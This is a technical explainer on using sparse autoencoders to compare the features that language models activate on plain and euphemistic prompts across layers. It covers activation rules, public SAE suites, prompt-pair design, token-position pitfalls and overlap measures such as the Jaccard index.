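# Comparing sparse autoencoder feature sets across prompts and layers in language models

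## Sparse autoencoders and the features active on a prompt

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal state into a short list of active features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable kind of content, such as legal terms or the Golden Gate Bridge. The overlap between the lists for two texts is some evidence of how similarly the model represents them. For example, "My grandfather died" and "My grandfather passed away" report the same event, the second with a euphemism. Comparing their active features at each layer can help show whether the model represents the same content in both cases, and from which layer on.

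Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of pairs of plain and euphemistic prompts across all the layers of a model. The evidence comes mainly from related comparisons of paraphrases, translations, and reworded harmful requests.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Each part takes the vector at a position as input and adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream.

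*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream after a layer as the overall result of the computation up to that point. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, contrasts this accumulated information with the attention and MLP outputs, which show only what one component contributed. The residual stream is therefore the natural place to look for what the model represents at a certain depth. At the token "died", it starts as little more than the identity of the word, and later layers add information that attention has carried over from "My grandfather". Because attention in these models cannot use later tokens, the residual stream at "passed" contains nothing from "away" and cannot establish that the sentence is about a death.

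The individual entries of the vector are hard to interpret. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, attribute this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The network can give each feature a direction that is not quite perpendicular to the others, which works as long as few features are active at once. On this view, a single entry mixes many features. Comparing two whole vectors gives a single similarity score, which doesn't show what the two prompts share. An SAE is an attempt to recover the separate feature directions.

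### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. Given a residual-stream vector x with n entries, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the result:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. A feature's score is the product of its row and x, plus its bias, which is its entry in b_enc. The activation function σ converts the scores into activations, which are never negative and nearly all zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds everything up. Some papers call the features "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the language model itself may use.

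Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues used, up to notation, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity loss, the sum of all activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. The network could lower the sparsity loss without using fewer features by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction. Many features have been found to match a human concept, but neither term measures this, so the loss does not guarantee it for any particular feature.

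### Which features count as active

The activation function settles which features are active, and the main SAE designs differ here.

ReLU, the oldest choice, replaces negative scores with zero and keeps every positive score, however small. Any further sparsity has to come from the sparsity term, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this term also shrinks the strength of the features that remain.

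TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The designer chooses K in advance, so the loss needs only its reconstruction term. A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of K scores per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with a sparsity term, λ‖f(x)‖₀, that counts the active features instead of summing their strengths as the older loss did. A tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so the term's ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is usually zero. They therefore trained the thresholds with an approximate gradient called a straight-through estimator.

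For comparing prompts, the practical difference between TopK and JumpReLU is whether a feature's selection depends on the strength of other features. It does under TopK, so a feature can drop out of one prompt's list merely because other features were stronger there. He and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to switch to thresholds after training. JumpReLU applies a threshold to each feature independently.

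A toy example shows how an SAE turns a vector into a set of features. The residual stream has two entries, and the SAE has five features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal these directions, and every bias is zero except feature 5's, which is −1.9. The vector (2, 1) then gives the scores 2, 1, −2, −1 and 0.1, and the vector (2, 0.3) gives 2, 0.3, −2, −0.3 and −0.46.

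| Rule | Active on (2, 1) | Active on (2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | {1, 2, 5} | {1, 2} |
| TopK with K = 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 | {1, 2} | {1} |

TopK gives the same feature set for both vectors, although feature 2 has an activation of 1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. JumpReLU gives different sets because it zeroes the 0.3 activation. From the JumpReLU activations, the decoder reconstructs the first vector exactly, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), but it reconstructs the second as (2, 0) instead of (2, 0.3).

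### Width, L0, dictionary and active set

The full list of features that one SAE has learned is its dictionary, and the number of features in the dictionary is its width. The toy SAE has a width of 5. L0 is the number of features active at one token position, usually given as an average over many tokens; for the two toy vectors under JumpReLU it is 1.5. The active set contains the features whose activation is above zero for a given prompt, layer and token position. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, writes it for a text s and a layer ℓ, at the last token of the text, as

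F_ℓ(s) = { i : a_i(s) > 0 }

where a_i(s) is the activation of feature i in the SAE for layer ℓ. With JumpReLU, "above zero" means "above the feature's own threshold", so faint traces mostly stay out.

Real dictionaries are far larger, but the sets of active features remain small. Karne used SAEs with 16,384 features and an L0 between 10 and 20 on all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. At each layer, a sentence is therefore represented by about one in a thousand of the available features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

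The number of active features depends on the SAE as well as the prompt. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two 16K-wide SAEs with L0 values of 42.0 and 81.5. The same sentence has about twice as many active features in the second SAE as in the first, and neither number is the true count.

An active set also omits some of the information in the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs that explained at least 65% of the variance in those activations, but no feature accounts for what the reconstruction missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that information is absent, because a dictionary can split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature can fire in some cases where a general one would be expected to. For example, a general feature for death might fire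 on "died" but not on "passed away", where a narrower feature for condolences fires instead. The sets would differ, even though the model might represent the death equally well in both sentences.

### Public suites and the layers they cover

Comparing two prompts at every layer of a model requires an SAE for each layer, and few researchers have the resources to train that many. To build Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Most layer-by-layer work therefore relies on a few public suites. The table lists their residual-stream SAEs, with the widths available at all the layers shown. Gemma layers are numbered from zero.

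| Suite | Model | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | 16K, 65K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | 16K, 131K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 9, 20, 31 | 16K, 131K |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 | 131K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, pretrained and instruction-tuned | all | 16K, 262K |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, base model | all 32 | 32K, 128K |

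The instruction-tuned rows matter most for questions about refusal, because instruction tuning turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, which we expect to decline requests. The first Gemma Scope covers only three layers of an instruction-tuned model, too few to show at which layer two prompts begin to activate similar features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with SAEs that were first trained on the pretrained models and then trained further on chat data, using real user prompts and replies generated by the Gemma models.

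According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the model cards for Gemma Scope 2 give target L0 ranges of about 10–20 (small), 30–60 (medium) and 60–150 (big), and the medium SAEs exist only for some layers. A study that needs every layer therefore has to use either the small SAEs, which give rather short lists of active features, or the big ones, which give rather long lists.

Llama Scope contains 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites within a layer and two widths. He et al. trained them with TopK, then replaced the fixed K with a threshold that leaves K features active on average. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for every layer of Alibaba's instruction-tuned 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models, along with a separate suite, Qwen-Scope, for the base models.

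*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the Gemma and Llama suites were trained without the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a sequence. A feature list taken at one of these tokens therefore comes from a kind of vector that the SAE never learned to reconstruct.

Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 512 at layer 10 has no particular relation to feature 512 at layer 11. Crosscoders are an exception because they learn one dictionary from several layers at once, and Gemma Scope 2 includes one for four layers of each model. Two prompts at the same layer pass through the same SAE, so a given number refers to the same feature for both.

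### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each feature they discuss. One feature is easy to name because nearly all of its strong activations fall on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

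Reading passages by hand is impractical for thousands of features, so a language model usually does it. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of every neuron in GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAE features. A language model reads samples of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in Cunningham and colleagues' layer 1 dictionary, the label for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the second label is no use for predicting when its feature is active.

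Later versions simplify the test. McDougall and colleagues show the labelling model passages on which the feature fires and passages on which it does not, ask for an explanation, and then have the model sort a shuffled list into the two groups. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline with cheaper scoring methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling and scoring 540 features with that pipeline cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring. At that rate, 16,384 features at each of 62 layers would cost more than $90,000. Cost may be one reason why Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, offered Karne labels for only layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of Gemma-3-27B.

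Labels can make comparisons of active sets misleading, because a label describes the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, while the active set includes every feature with an activation above zero. Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as activation weakens. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A shared feature labelled "death" may be only weakly active on one of the two grandfather sentences, so its label is best treated as a hypothesis to test separately.

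A harm feature is one that responds to harmful content in a request. Templeton and colleagues found such features for dangerous and criminal content, including the production of bioweapons. A refusal feature is one associated with the model declining a request. It counts as a cause of refusal only if someone has changed its activation and seen the model's behaviour change as a result.

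## Choosing prompt pairs and extracting their active features

A direct sentence and its euphemistic version differ in more than politeness. Compared with "The company fired Anna", "The company let Anna go" uses different wording, is one word longer, and has a milder tone. Its meaning also differs slightly, because "fired" often suggests that Anna did something wrong. Each of these differences can change which features are active, so if the two sentences share only half of their features, that figure alone doesn't show which difference is responsible.

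### What a euphemism changes

In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in tone. They replaced the euphemism in each of 1,382 passages from American web pages with its plain meaning, such as "poor" for "low-income", and scored both versions with a classifier for sentiment and offensive language. On average, the plain version had a 54.6% higher probability of a negative label and a 30.0% higher probability of an offensive one. The effect varied widely between expressions. Replacing "between jobs" raised the negative score by 263%, while replacing "armed conflict" raised it by 3%.

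Tone is part of what a text conveys, so we shouldn't expect the two sets of active features to match completely, even for a model that handles "let go" perfectly.

Meaning can change too, since "between jobs" implies that another job is coming and "unemployed" does not. Such differences are hard to remove because euphemisms often work by leaving something out or adding a hopeful suggestion.

A study should also include both common euphemisms and rare or newly coined ones. Lee, Feldman and Peng (2022), in *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task*, note that expressions gain and lose euphemistic meanings over time, a process known as the euphemism treadmill. "Passed away" is so common that a model may treat it as an ordinary synonym of "died", so high overlap for that pair would be weak evidence about less familiar euphemisms.

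### Five texts for each item

One way to separate these causes is to write five short texts for each item, all with the same ending.

| Text | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | The company fired Anna last week. |
| Euphemistic | The company let Anna go last week. |
| Neutral paraphrase | The company sacked Anna last week. |
| Unrelated partner | The choir visited Norway last week. |
| Literal use of the euphemism's words | The sailor let the rope go last week. |

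The main comparison is between the direct text and the euphemistic text. Comparing the direct text with the neutral paraphrase shows how much the set of active features changes when the wording changes but the tone stays plain. Comparing the direct text with the unrelated partner shows how many active features two sentences share just because they have the same language, similar lengths and similar endings.

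The literal text, about a rope, shares the words "let" and "go" with the euphemistic text but uses them in a different sense. If the euphemistic text shares more features with the literal text than with the direct text, its active set probably reflects those words more than the loss of a job.

The controls are imperfect. "Sacked" replaces one word with one, whereas "let … go" replaces one word with two. "Gave Anna the sack" would be closer in that respect, but it is more informal. The literal text also changes the people and objects, so its features differ from those of the euphemistic text for reasons other than the sense of "let go". Averaging out these differences requires many items with different nouns and verbs.

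No published study appears to have used all five texts, but there are precedents for each part. Karne paired each of 300 sentences with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence came from the same collection, was in the same language and script, and was within three words of the original's length. The English originals averaged 21.4 words, the paraphrases 22.3 and the unrelated sentences 21.3.

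For the literal texts, Gavidia and colleagues list 58 terms that they found in both euphemistic and literal use, including "pass away", "between jobs" and "let … go". They found another 71 terms, such as "senior citizen", only as euphemisms, so these have no obvious literal partner and don't suit the five-text design. The corpus passages average 65 words, so a researcher who wants short, matched prompts would do better to take the terms from the corpus and write new sentences.

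The surrounding text should be the same in all five prompts. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) show how much this text can affect feature activations. They gave 1,000 English prompts to eight language models and altered the prompts in six ways, including adding irrelevant context, wrapping the request in a different format, and making small changes to punctuation or wording. They then measured how much feature activations changed at a token that the alteration left in place, counting only features with large changes that recurred in the same direction.

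In all 27 SAEs that Mei and Ma tested, changes of context or format had larger effects than small edits. When they scaled each SAE's results so that the average over the six alterations was 1, the gap between the two groups was 0.874. They measured how much activations changed, not which features became active or inactive, so their result is only indirect evidence about active sets. Still, replacing "fired" with "let go" is a small change of wording, and an unintended difference in the template could easily have a larger effect.

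### Checking that the meaning is the same

Comparing the features of two texts can show whether a model represents their meaning the same way only if the texts mean the same thing. Researchers check this with human judges, sentence embeddings, or both.

Karne generated the paraphrases with Claude Opus 4.6, instructing it to change the vocabulary and structure but keep the same strength of claim, so that "outbreak" could not become "epidemic" and "may" could not become "will". Karne then computed sentence embeddings with LaBSE, a multilingual model that represents each sentence as a single vector and is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Karne kept a paraphrase only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the original's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Of the 300 English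 paraphrases, 97 needed more than one attempt to pass.

Native speakers then judged whether each surviving paraphrase preserved the meaning and sounded natural. They corrected 12 of the 300 English paraphrases, 11 of them because the meaning was wrong. In Serbian they corrected 88, 74 of them for the same reason. All of these paraphrases had passed the embedding filter, so the filter helps discard bad candidates but can't replace the judges.

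Embedding scores can also be unreliable for euphemisms. They may be high for "let Anna go" and "let the rope go" because the words match, and low for a good but unusual euphemism because the words don't. A strict filter would then remove the pairs that make the study interesting. The procedure is also partly circular, because an embedding model is itself a language model, and if it represents sentences somewhat as the studied model does, the filter selects pairs that were already likely to have similar features.

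The question put to human judges should be chosen carefully, because they can agree on what a term means but disagree about whether it is a euphemism. Gavidia and colleagues asked five annotators to mark terms in 500 passages as euphemistic or not and to write down what each term meant. Pairs of annotators gave the same label only 71.74% of the time on average. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.415. Some of the disagreement was only about the label, since annotators unanimously read "slim" as "skinny" and "overweight" as "fat" in passages where they disagreed about whether the terms were euphemisms.

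When comparing features, the interpretation of a sentence matters more than its label. A researcher can show judges the euphemistic sentence by itself, ask them to write its meaning in plain words, and keep the item if nearly all of them write something like "the company fired Anna". A later question can cover tone and setting. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Turkish and English euphemisms, asks annotators to judge functional, semantic and pragmatic equivalence, which is stricter than checking whether two expressions state the same facts. "Fired" and "let go" state the same facts but might not be pragmatically equivalent, since a manager may choose "let go" to avoid saying "fired".

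### From a prompt to a stored set

Once the texts are ready, extraction takes five steps:

1. Split the prompt into tokens, with the same template for every text, and run the model on it.
2. Save the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and token position.
3. Pass that vector through the encoder of the SAE for the same model and layer.
4. Apply the SAE's own activation rule, such as TopK or JumpReLU.
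5. Store the numbers of the features that remain above zero, along with their activations.

Running this for 300 items with five texts each, on a model with 62 layers, produces 93,000 active sets. At roughly 20 features per set, the data is small enough to save the activations along with the feature numbers. The activations are needed to check how close each feature was to its threshold.

The vector must come from the same place in the model as the SAE's training vectors. An SAE for the residual stream after layer 10 will still produce a list of features if given an attention output or a vector from layer 11, but the list will be meaningless. Checking the reconstruction error helps catch such mistakes. If the decoder rebuilds the vectors much worse than the SAE's documentation reports, the site, the scaling or the model version is probably wrong.

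The choice of position in step 2 needs more thought, because some positions give high overlap whatever the prompts mean.

### Shared beginnings

"The company fired Anna last week" and "The company let Anna go last week" start with the same two words. Because of the model's structure, their active sets at those words are identical at every layer.

Write x_ℓ(t) for the residual-stream vector at position t after ℓ layers. Leaving out normalisation steps, a layer computes

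u_ℓ(t) = x_{ℓ−1}(t) + Attn_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}(1), …, x_{ℓ−1}(t))

x_ℓ(t) = u_ℓ(t) + MLP_ℓ(u_ℓ(t))

With causal attention, each position in a prompt can use only itself and earlier positions. If two prompts have the same tokens up to position t, their vectors at these positions are equal before the first layer, because they depend only on the tokens and their positions. The first layer therefore produces equal outputs at these positions, and so does each later layer. The SAE then receives the same vectors for both prompts up to position t and must return the same features.

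In theory, two prompts with the same beginning have identical features over that beginning. In practice, rounding can differ slightly when the prompts have different lengths, so a feature very close to its threshold may occasionally be active in only one of them. Large differences point to a mistake in the code, such as letting the model attend to padding, so comparing shared beginnings is a good test.

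These positions provide no information about euphemisms, so they don't belong in an average. The problem is greatest with chat models, where a long system prompt may come before the user's request. Suppose a system prompt activates 300 features across its tokens, and two requests each activate 60 others, with none in common. Combining the features from all tokens gives sets that share 300 of 420 features, or 71%, all from the system prompt.

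### Shared endings

The last token is a better choice because attention there can draw on the whole prompt. But if both prompts end in the same token, their features will look alike in the earliest layers.

The residual stream at a full stop starts as the full stop's embedding, the vector the model assigns to that token before the first layer. In Gemma and Llama models, this starting vector is the same after any sentence. (GPT-2 adds a second vector for the position, so the match is exact only if the sentences have the same number of tokens.) Attention in the first layer can bring in the identities of earlier words, but not anything that later layers compute about them. After one or two layers, the residual stream at the full stop may therefore still consist largely of its starting vector. "The company fired Anna last week." and "The choir visited Norway last week." could then share many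 active features there, most of them related to full stops.

This could explain why, in Karne's results, the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases fell over the first layer or two before it rose. Sentences in both languages usually end in a full stop, so the high initial overlap may reflect punctuation more than meaning. Karne did not test this explanation.

Different final tokens reduce overlap in the earliest layers. If the prompts end in "fired" and "go", their starting vectors differ, so low overlap in those layers is not evidence that the model represents the events differently. A shared final token at least gives all five texts the same starting vector. It then raises overlap for the unrelated partner as well as for the euphemism, so only the euphemism's overlap beyond the partner's needs an explanation in terms of meaning.

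Researchers can compare active features at "last", "week" and the full stop in the example sentences. At "last", the model has just processed "fired Anna" or "let Anna go". "Week" and the full stop are further from the expression, and other features may have become active by then. Comparing features at all three positions shows whether a result depends on one token. Researchers can also compare "fired" directly with "go", but the feature sets then reflect the difference in tokens as well as any difference in meaning.

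In a chat template, several fixed tokens follow the request, ending with a marker that opens the model's turn. All prompts share these tokens, so early-layer features will be similar there too. At the last marker, the model is about to produce the first word of its answer, so some active features may relate more to the reply than to the request. Two very different requests could share features because both call for a polite explanation. This position is still useful for studying refusal if the SAE can reconstruct the vectors at these markers, some of which may have been missing from its training data.

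### Last token, average or all tokens

A researcher can also combine several token positions instead of choosing one. The two common methods are to average the residual-stream vectors and encode the average (mean pooling), or to collect every feature that is active at any token (the union).

The toy SAE from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. If all thresholds are 0.5 and a prompt has three tokens with the vectors (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0.9), feature 1 is active at the first two tokens and feature 2 is active at the last.

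| Reading | Vector or vectors encoded | Active set |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | (0, 0.9) | {2} |
| Mean pooling | (1.33, 0.3) | {1} |
| Union | all three separately | {1, 2} |

Mean pooling loses feature 2 because its score of 0.9 shrinks to 0.3 in the average. A feature's score on the average vector is the average of its scores at the individual tokens, since the encoder only multiplies and adds before it applies the threshold. A feature that scores near zero at 24 of 25 tokens must therefore score about 25 times its threshold at the other token to be active in the average. Mean pooling favours features that stay active through much of the text, such as those for its language or general topic, and would probably lose a feature that responds only to "fired".

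The union keeps such features, but the set grows with the length of the prompt. If a short prompt has 120 features in its union and a longer one has 200, they can share at most 120, so the shared features make up no more than 60% of the two sets combined. A euphemism that takes more words than the direct phrase can therefore lower the overlap even when the meaning is the same. Averaging the activations after encoding doesn't help, because a feature that is active at any token has an average above zero, so the resulting set is again the union.

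Reading features at only one token avoids most of this growth. Karne compared Serbian sentences in Latin script with the same sentences in Cyrillic, which took 5.4 more tokens on average. The difference in token count was almost uncorrelated with the size of the active sets at the last token (r = 0.027).

Karne also repeated the main overlap measurements with mean pooling and max pooling. Only the last token cleanly separated the sentence pairs of interest from their baselines. Mean pooling kept the comparisons in the same order but gave erratic values across layers. Max pooling gave overlaps close to 1, so it can't distinguish related texts from unrelated ones.

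The appendix does not specify whether Karne took the maximum over residual-stream vectors or over feature activations. Taking the maximum over feature activations gives the union, while taking it over each entry of the residual stream gives an artificial vector unlike anything in the SAE's training data. The result supports using the last token with these SAEs, but it isn't a direct test of the union.

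Comparing two prompts only at the last token can miss features they share. A feature for job loss might be active at "fired" in one prompt and at "go" in the other, but not at the full stop. Comparing the prompts at those words would find it. Low overlap at one position therefore doesn't show that the prompts have no such feature in common elsewhere.

### Features close to the threshold

If most active features were barely above their thresholds, small and unimportant changes to a prompt could replace much of the set.

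Karne checked whether the active features were mostly threshold noise at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, across all the texts in the study. A text had 22.4 active features on average. The median active feature had an activation 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features had activations within 10% of their thresholds. Karne concludes that the active sets consist mainly of features with substantial activations rather than threshold noise.

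This seems right for a single set, but comparisons are more sensitive. The 11.6% amounts to between two and three features per text, and others just below their thresholds may also enter. If three of 22 features drop out and three new ones appear, the two sets share 19 of 25 features, so small movements around the thresholds would reduce the overlap to 76%. This is an illustration, not a measured rate, but it shows why it is better to compare a euphemism's overlap with that of an ordinary paraphrase than with perfect overlap.

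A simple check is to repeat the analysis with only the features at least 10% above their thresholds. If the difference between euphemisms and paraphrases disappears, it was probably due to borderline features. Karne reports the margins for only one layer, so a study of every layer should compute them for each.

### How a TopK budget can push features out

With a TopK SAE, a feature can also become inactive because other features' scores have risen above its own. The invented scores below illustrate this for an SAE with K = 2 and features for job loss, workplaces and politeness.

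| Feature | Direct text | Euphemistic text |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Workplaces | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Active under TopK | job loss, workplaces | job loss, politeness |
| Active with a threshold of 1 | job loss, workplaces | all three |

The workplace feature has the same score in both texts, but TopK drops it from the second set because the politeness feature scores higher there. The sets then share only one of three features. With a fixed threshold, they share two of three and differ only in the politeness feature, which the euphemism added. This displacement is a particular concern here because a euphemism is likely to activate features for tone.

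In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features active on a text stay active on its paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with three dictionary widths and three values of K, and used GPT-4o to generate paraphrases that people then reviewed. The table gives the results for rare features, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors in a separate sample. A text counts as near the cutoff if the scores ranked K and K + 1 differ by less than 0.01.

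| K | Rare features still active on the paraphrase | Texts near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A larger K loses more features because, at K = 128, the lowest places go to weak features with such similar scores that a small change can reorder them. Dictionary width made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%. A larger K also improved reconstruction, so an SAE can look better by the usual standard and still give less stable feature sets. Common features, active on at least half of the vectors, were much more reliable, and 95.6% remained active even at the largest width and K.

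A feature's distance from the cutoff strongly predicted whether it would drop out. Huang and colleagues divided the active features into eight groups by this distance. In the closest group, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest. In one example, a feature fell from rank 128, the last place in the top K, to rank 155 when the paraphrase changed the description of the band BIGBANG from a musical entity that "transcends language" to a group that "surpasses language barriers". Huang and colleagues caution that many features in such examples had scores of zero or below, so they held a place in the top K without being active.

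These percentages don't directly apply to a comparison at the last token. Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors of each text before encoding them, although their SAEs were trained mainly on single tokens. The figures also depend on the texts and the model. SAEs with K at 128 and the largest width kept 58.5% of rare features on one collection of paraphrases and 46.7% on another. SAEs with the same K kept 92.9% for the Qwen2.5-1.5B model.

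A rare feature that becomes inactive under paraphrase may be behaving correctly, since it might respond to a particular word or grammatical form that the paraphrase removes. Features can also stay active for reasons unrelated to meaning. In another check on rare features, 69.0% stayed active on a true paraphrase, but 45.2% were also active on a paraphrase of a different text. Only the difference of 23.8 percentage points is evidence of shared content.

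With thresholds, features no longer compete to be active, but those near their thresholds are still unstable. Huang and colleagues examined a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope and found that 61.8% of the active features closest to their thresholds became inactive when the text was paraphrased, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. With either design, a missing feature's score may have changed only slightly, so it helps to save the scores of features that narrowly missed being active. If a feature's score is almost the same on both prompts, its absence from one set is weak evidence that the representations differ.

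Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs with an added penalty for features that drop out when a text is paraphrased. On held-out texts, this raised the share of rare features kept in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, but it did not help on Gemma-2-9B. Such an SAE would be poorly suited to comparing direct and euphemistic prompts. Its training rewards similar features for reworded texts, so some of the overlap between the prompts' features would come from the SAE's training objective rather than from the language model.

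## Measuring overlap and activation identity at one layer

After extraction, a researcher has two lists of active features with their activations, one for each prompt, from the same layer and token position. The simplest comparison counts the features that appear on both lists. Others also account for how strongly each feature fires. These measures can give quite different results for the same two prompts, so a claim that two prompts are "70% similar" means little without the name of the measure.

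The invented activations below serve as the example throughout.

| Feature | Direct prompt | Euphemistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 4 | 4 |
| f2 | 3 | 1 |
| f3 | 2 | 2 |
| f4 | 1 | 0 |
| f5 | 0 | 3 |
| f6 | 0 | 2 |

The features active on the direct prompt form the set A = {f1, f2, f3, f4}, and those active on the euphemistic prompt form the set B = {f1, f2, f3, f5, f6}. The intersection A ∩ B contains the three features active on both prompts, and the union A ∪ B contains all six. Vertical bars stand for the size of a set, so |A| = 4 and |B| = 5.

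### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/6 = 0.50

This measure is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It is suitable for testing whether two prompts activate the same features when an extra feature in either set should lower the score equally.

Jaccard values tend to look low. Two sets of 15 features that share 10 have an index of 10/20 = 0.50, although they have two-thirds of their features in common. For two sets of equal size n with k shared features, the union has 2n − k features, because adding the two sizes counts the shared features twice. This gives J = k/(2n − k), and solving for k gives

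k = 2nJ / (1 + J)

For example, Karne reports an average index of 0.63 between English sentences and their English paraphrases, across all layers of Gemma-3-27B. If both sets have 22 features, roughly the average at layer 31, an index of 0.63 means about 17 shared features, or 77% of each set. If the sets differ in size, |A| + |B| replaces 2n in the formula. In the worked example, this gives the correct number of shared features, 9 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 3.

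The index also has an upper limit that depends on the sizes of the sets. The shared features can't outnumber the smaller set, and the union is at least as big as the larger set, so

J ≤ min(|A|, |B|) / max(|A|, |B|)

If one prompt has 20 active features and the other has 60, the index is at most 20/60 = 0.33, even if all 20 features are among the 60. The index can therefore be low for a euphemism that activates all of the direct prompt's features along with many others. In the worked example, the limit is 4/5 = 0.80.

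With a TopK SAE the two sets normally have the same size, so this limit is not a concern. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the features active when a model answers a question directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. The SAEs for their two Qwen3 models kept 100 features in each case, and about half of them were the same in both. The overlap looks much smaller as a Jaccard index, which is about 50/150 = 0.33.

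### Overlap in each direction

Because the Jaccard index treats the two prompts alike, it can't distinguish a euphemism that adds features from one that removes them. Containment can, because it uses the size of only one set:

|A ∩ B| / |A| = 3/4 = 0.75

|A ∩ B| / |B| = 3/5 = 0.60

The first is the share of the direct prompt's features that are also active on the euphemism. The second is the share of the euphemism's features that are also active on the direct prompt. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two, or |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), which is 0.75 here. It is useful for checking whether the smaller set lies inside the larger one, but a very small set can score 1 too easily. For example, a prompt with only two active features, both common, could have an overlap coefficient of 1 with a prompt that has 60.

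Some papers instead report the fractions of features lost and gained. The newly inactive fraction is the share of the direct prompt's features that the euphemism lacks, |A \ B| / |A| = 1/4 = 0.25, where A \ B means the features in A but not in B. The newly active fraction is the share of the euphemism's features that the direct prompt lacks, |B \ A| / |B| = 2/5 = 0.40. Each is 1 minus the corresponding containment. A fraction is undefined if the set in its denominator is empty, which can happen with a threshold-based SAE. Such cases should be excluded from the average rather than counted as zeros.

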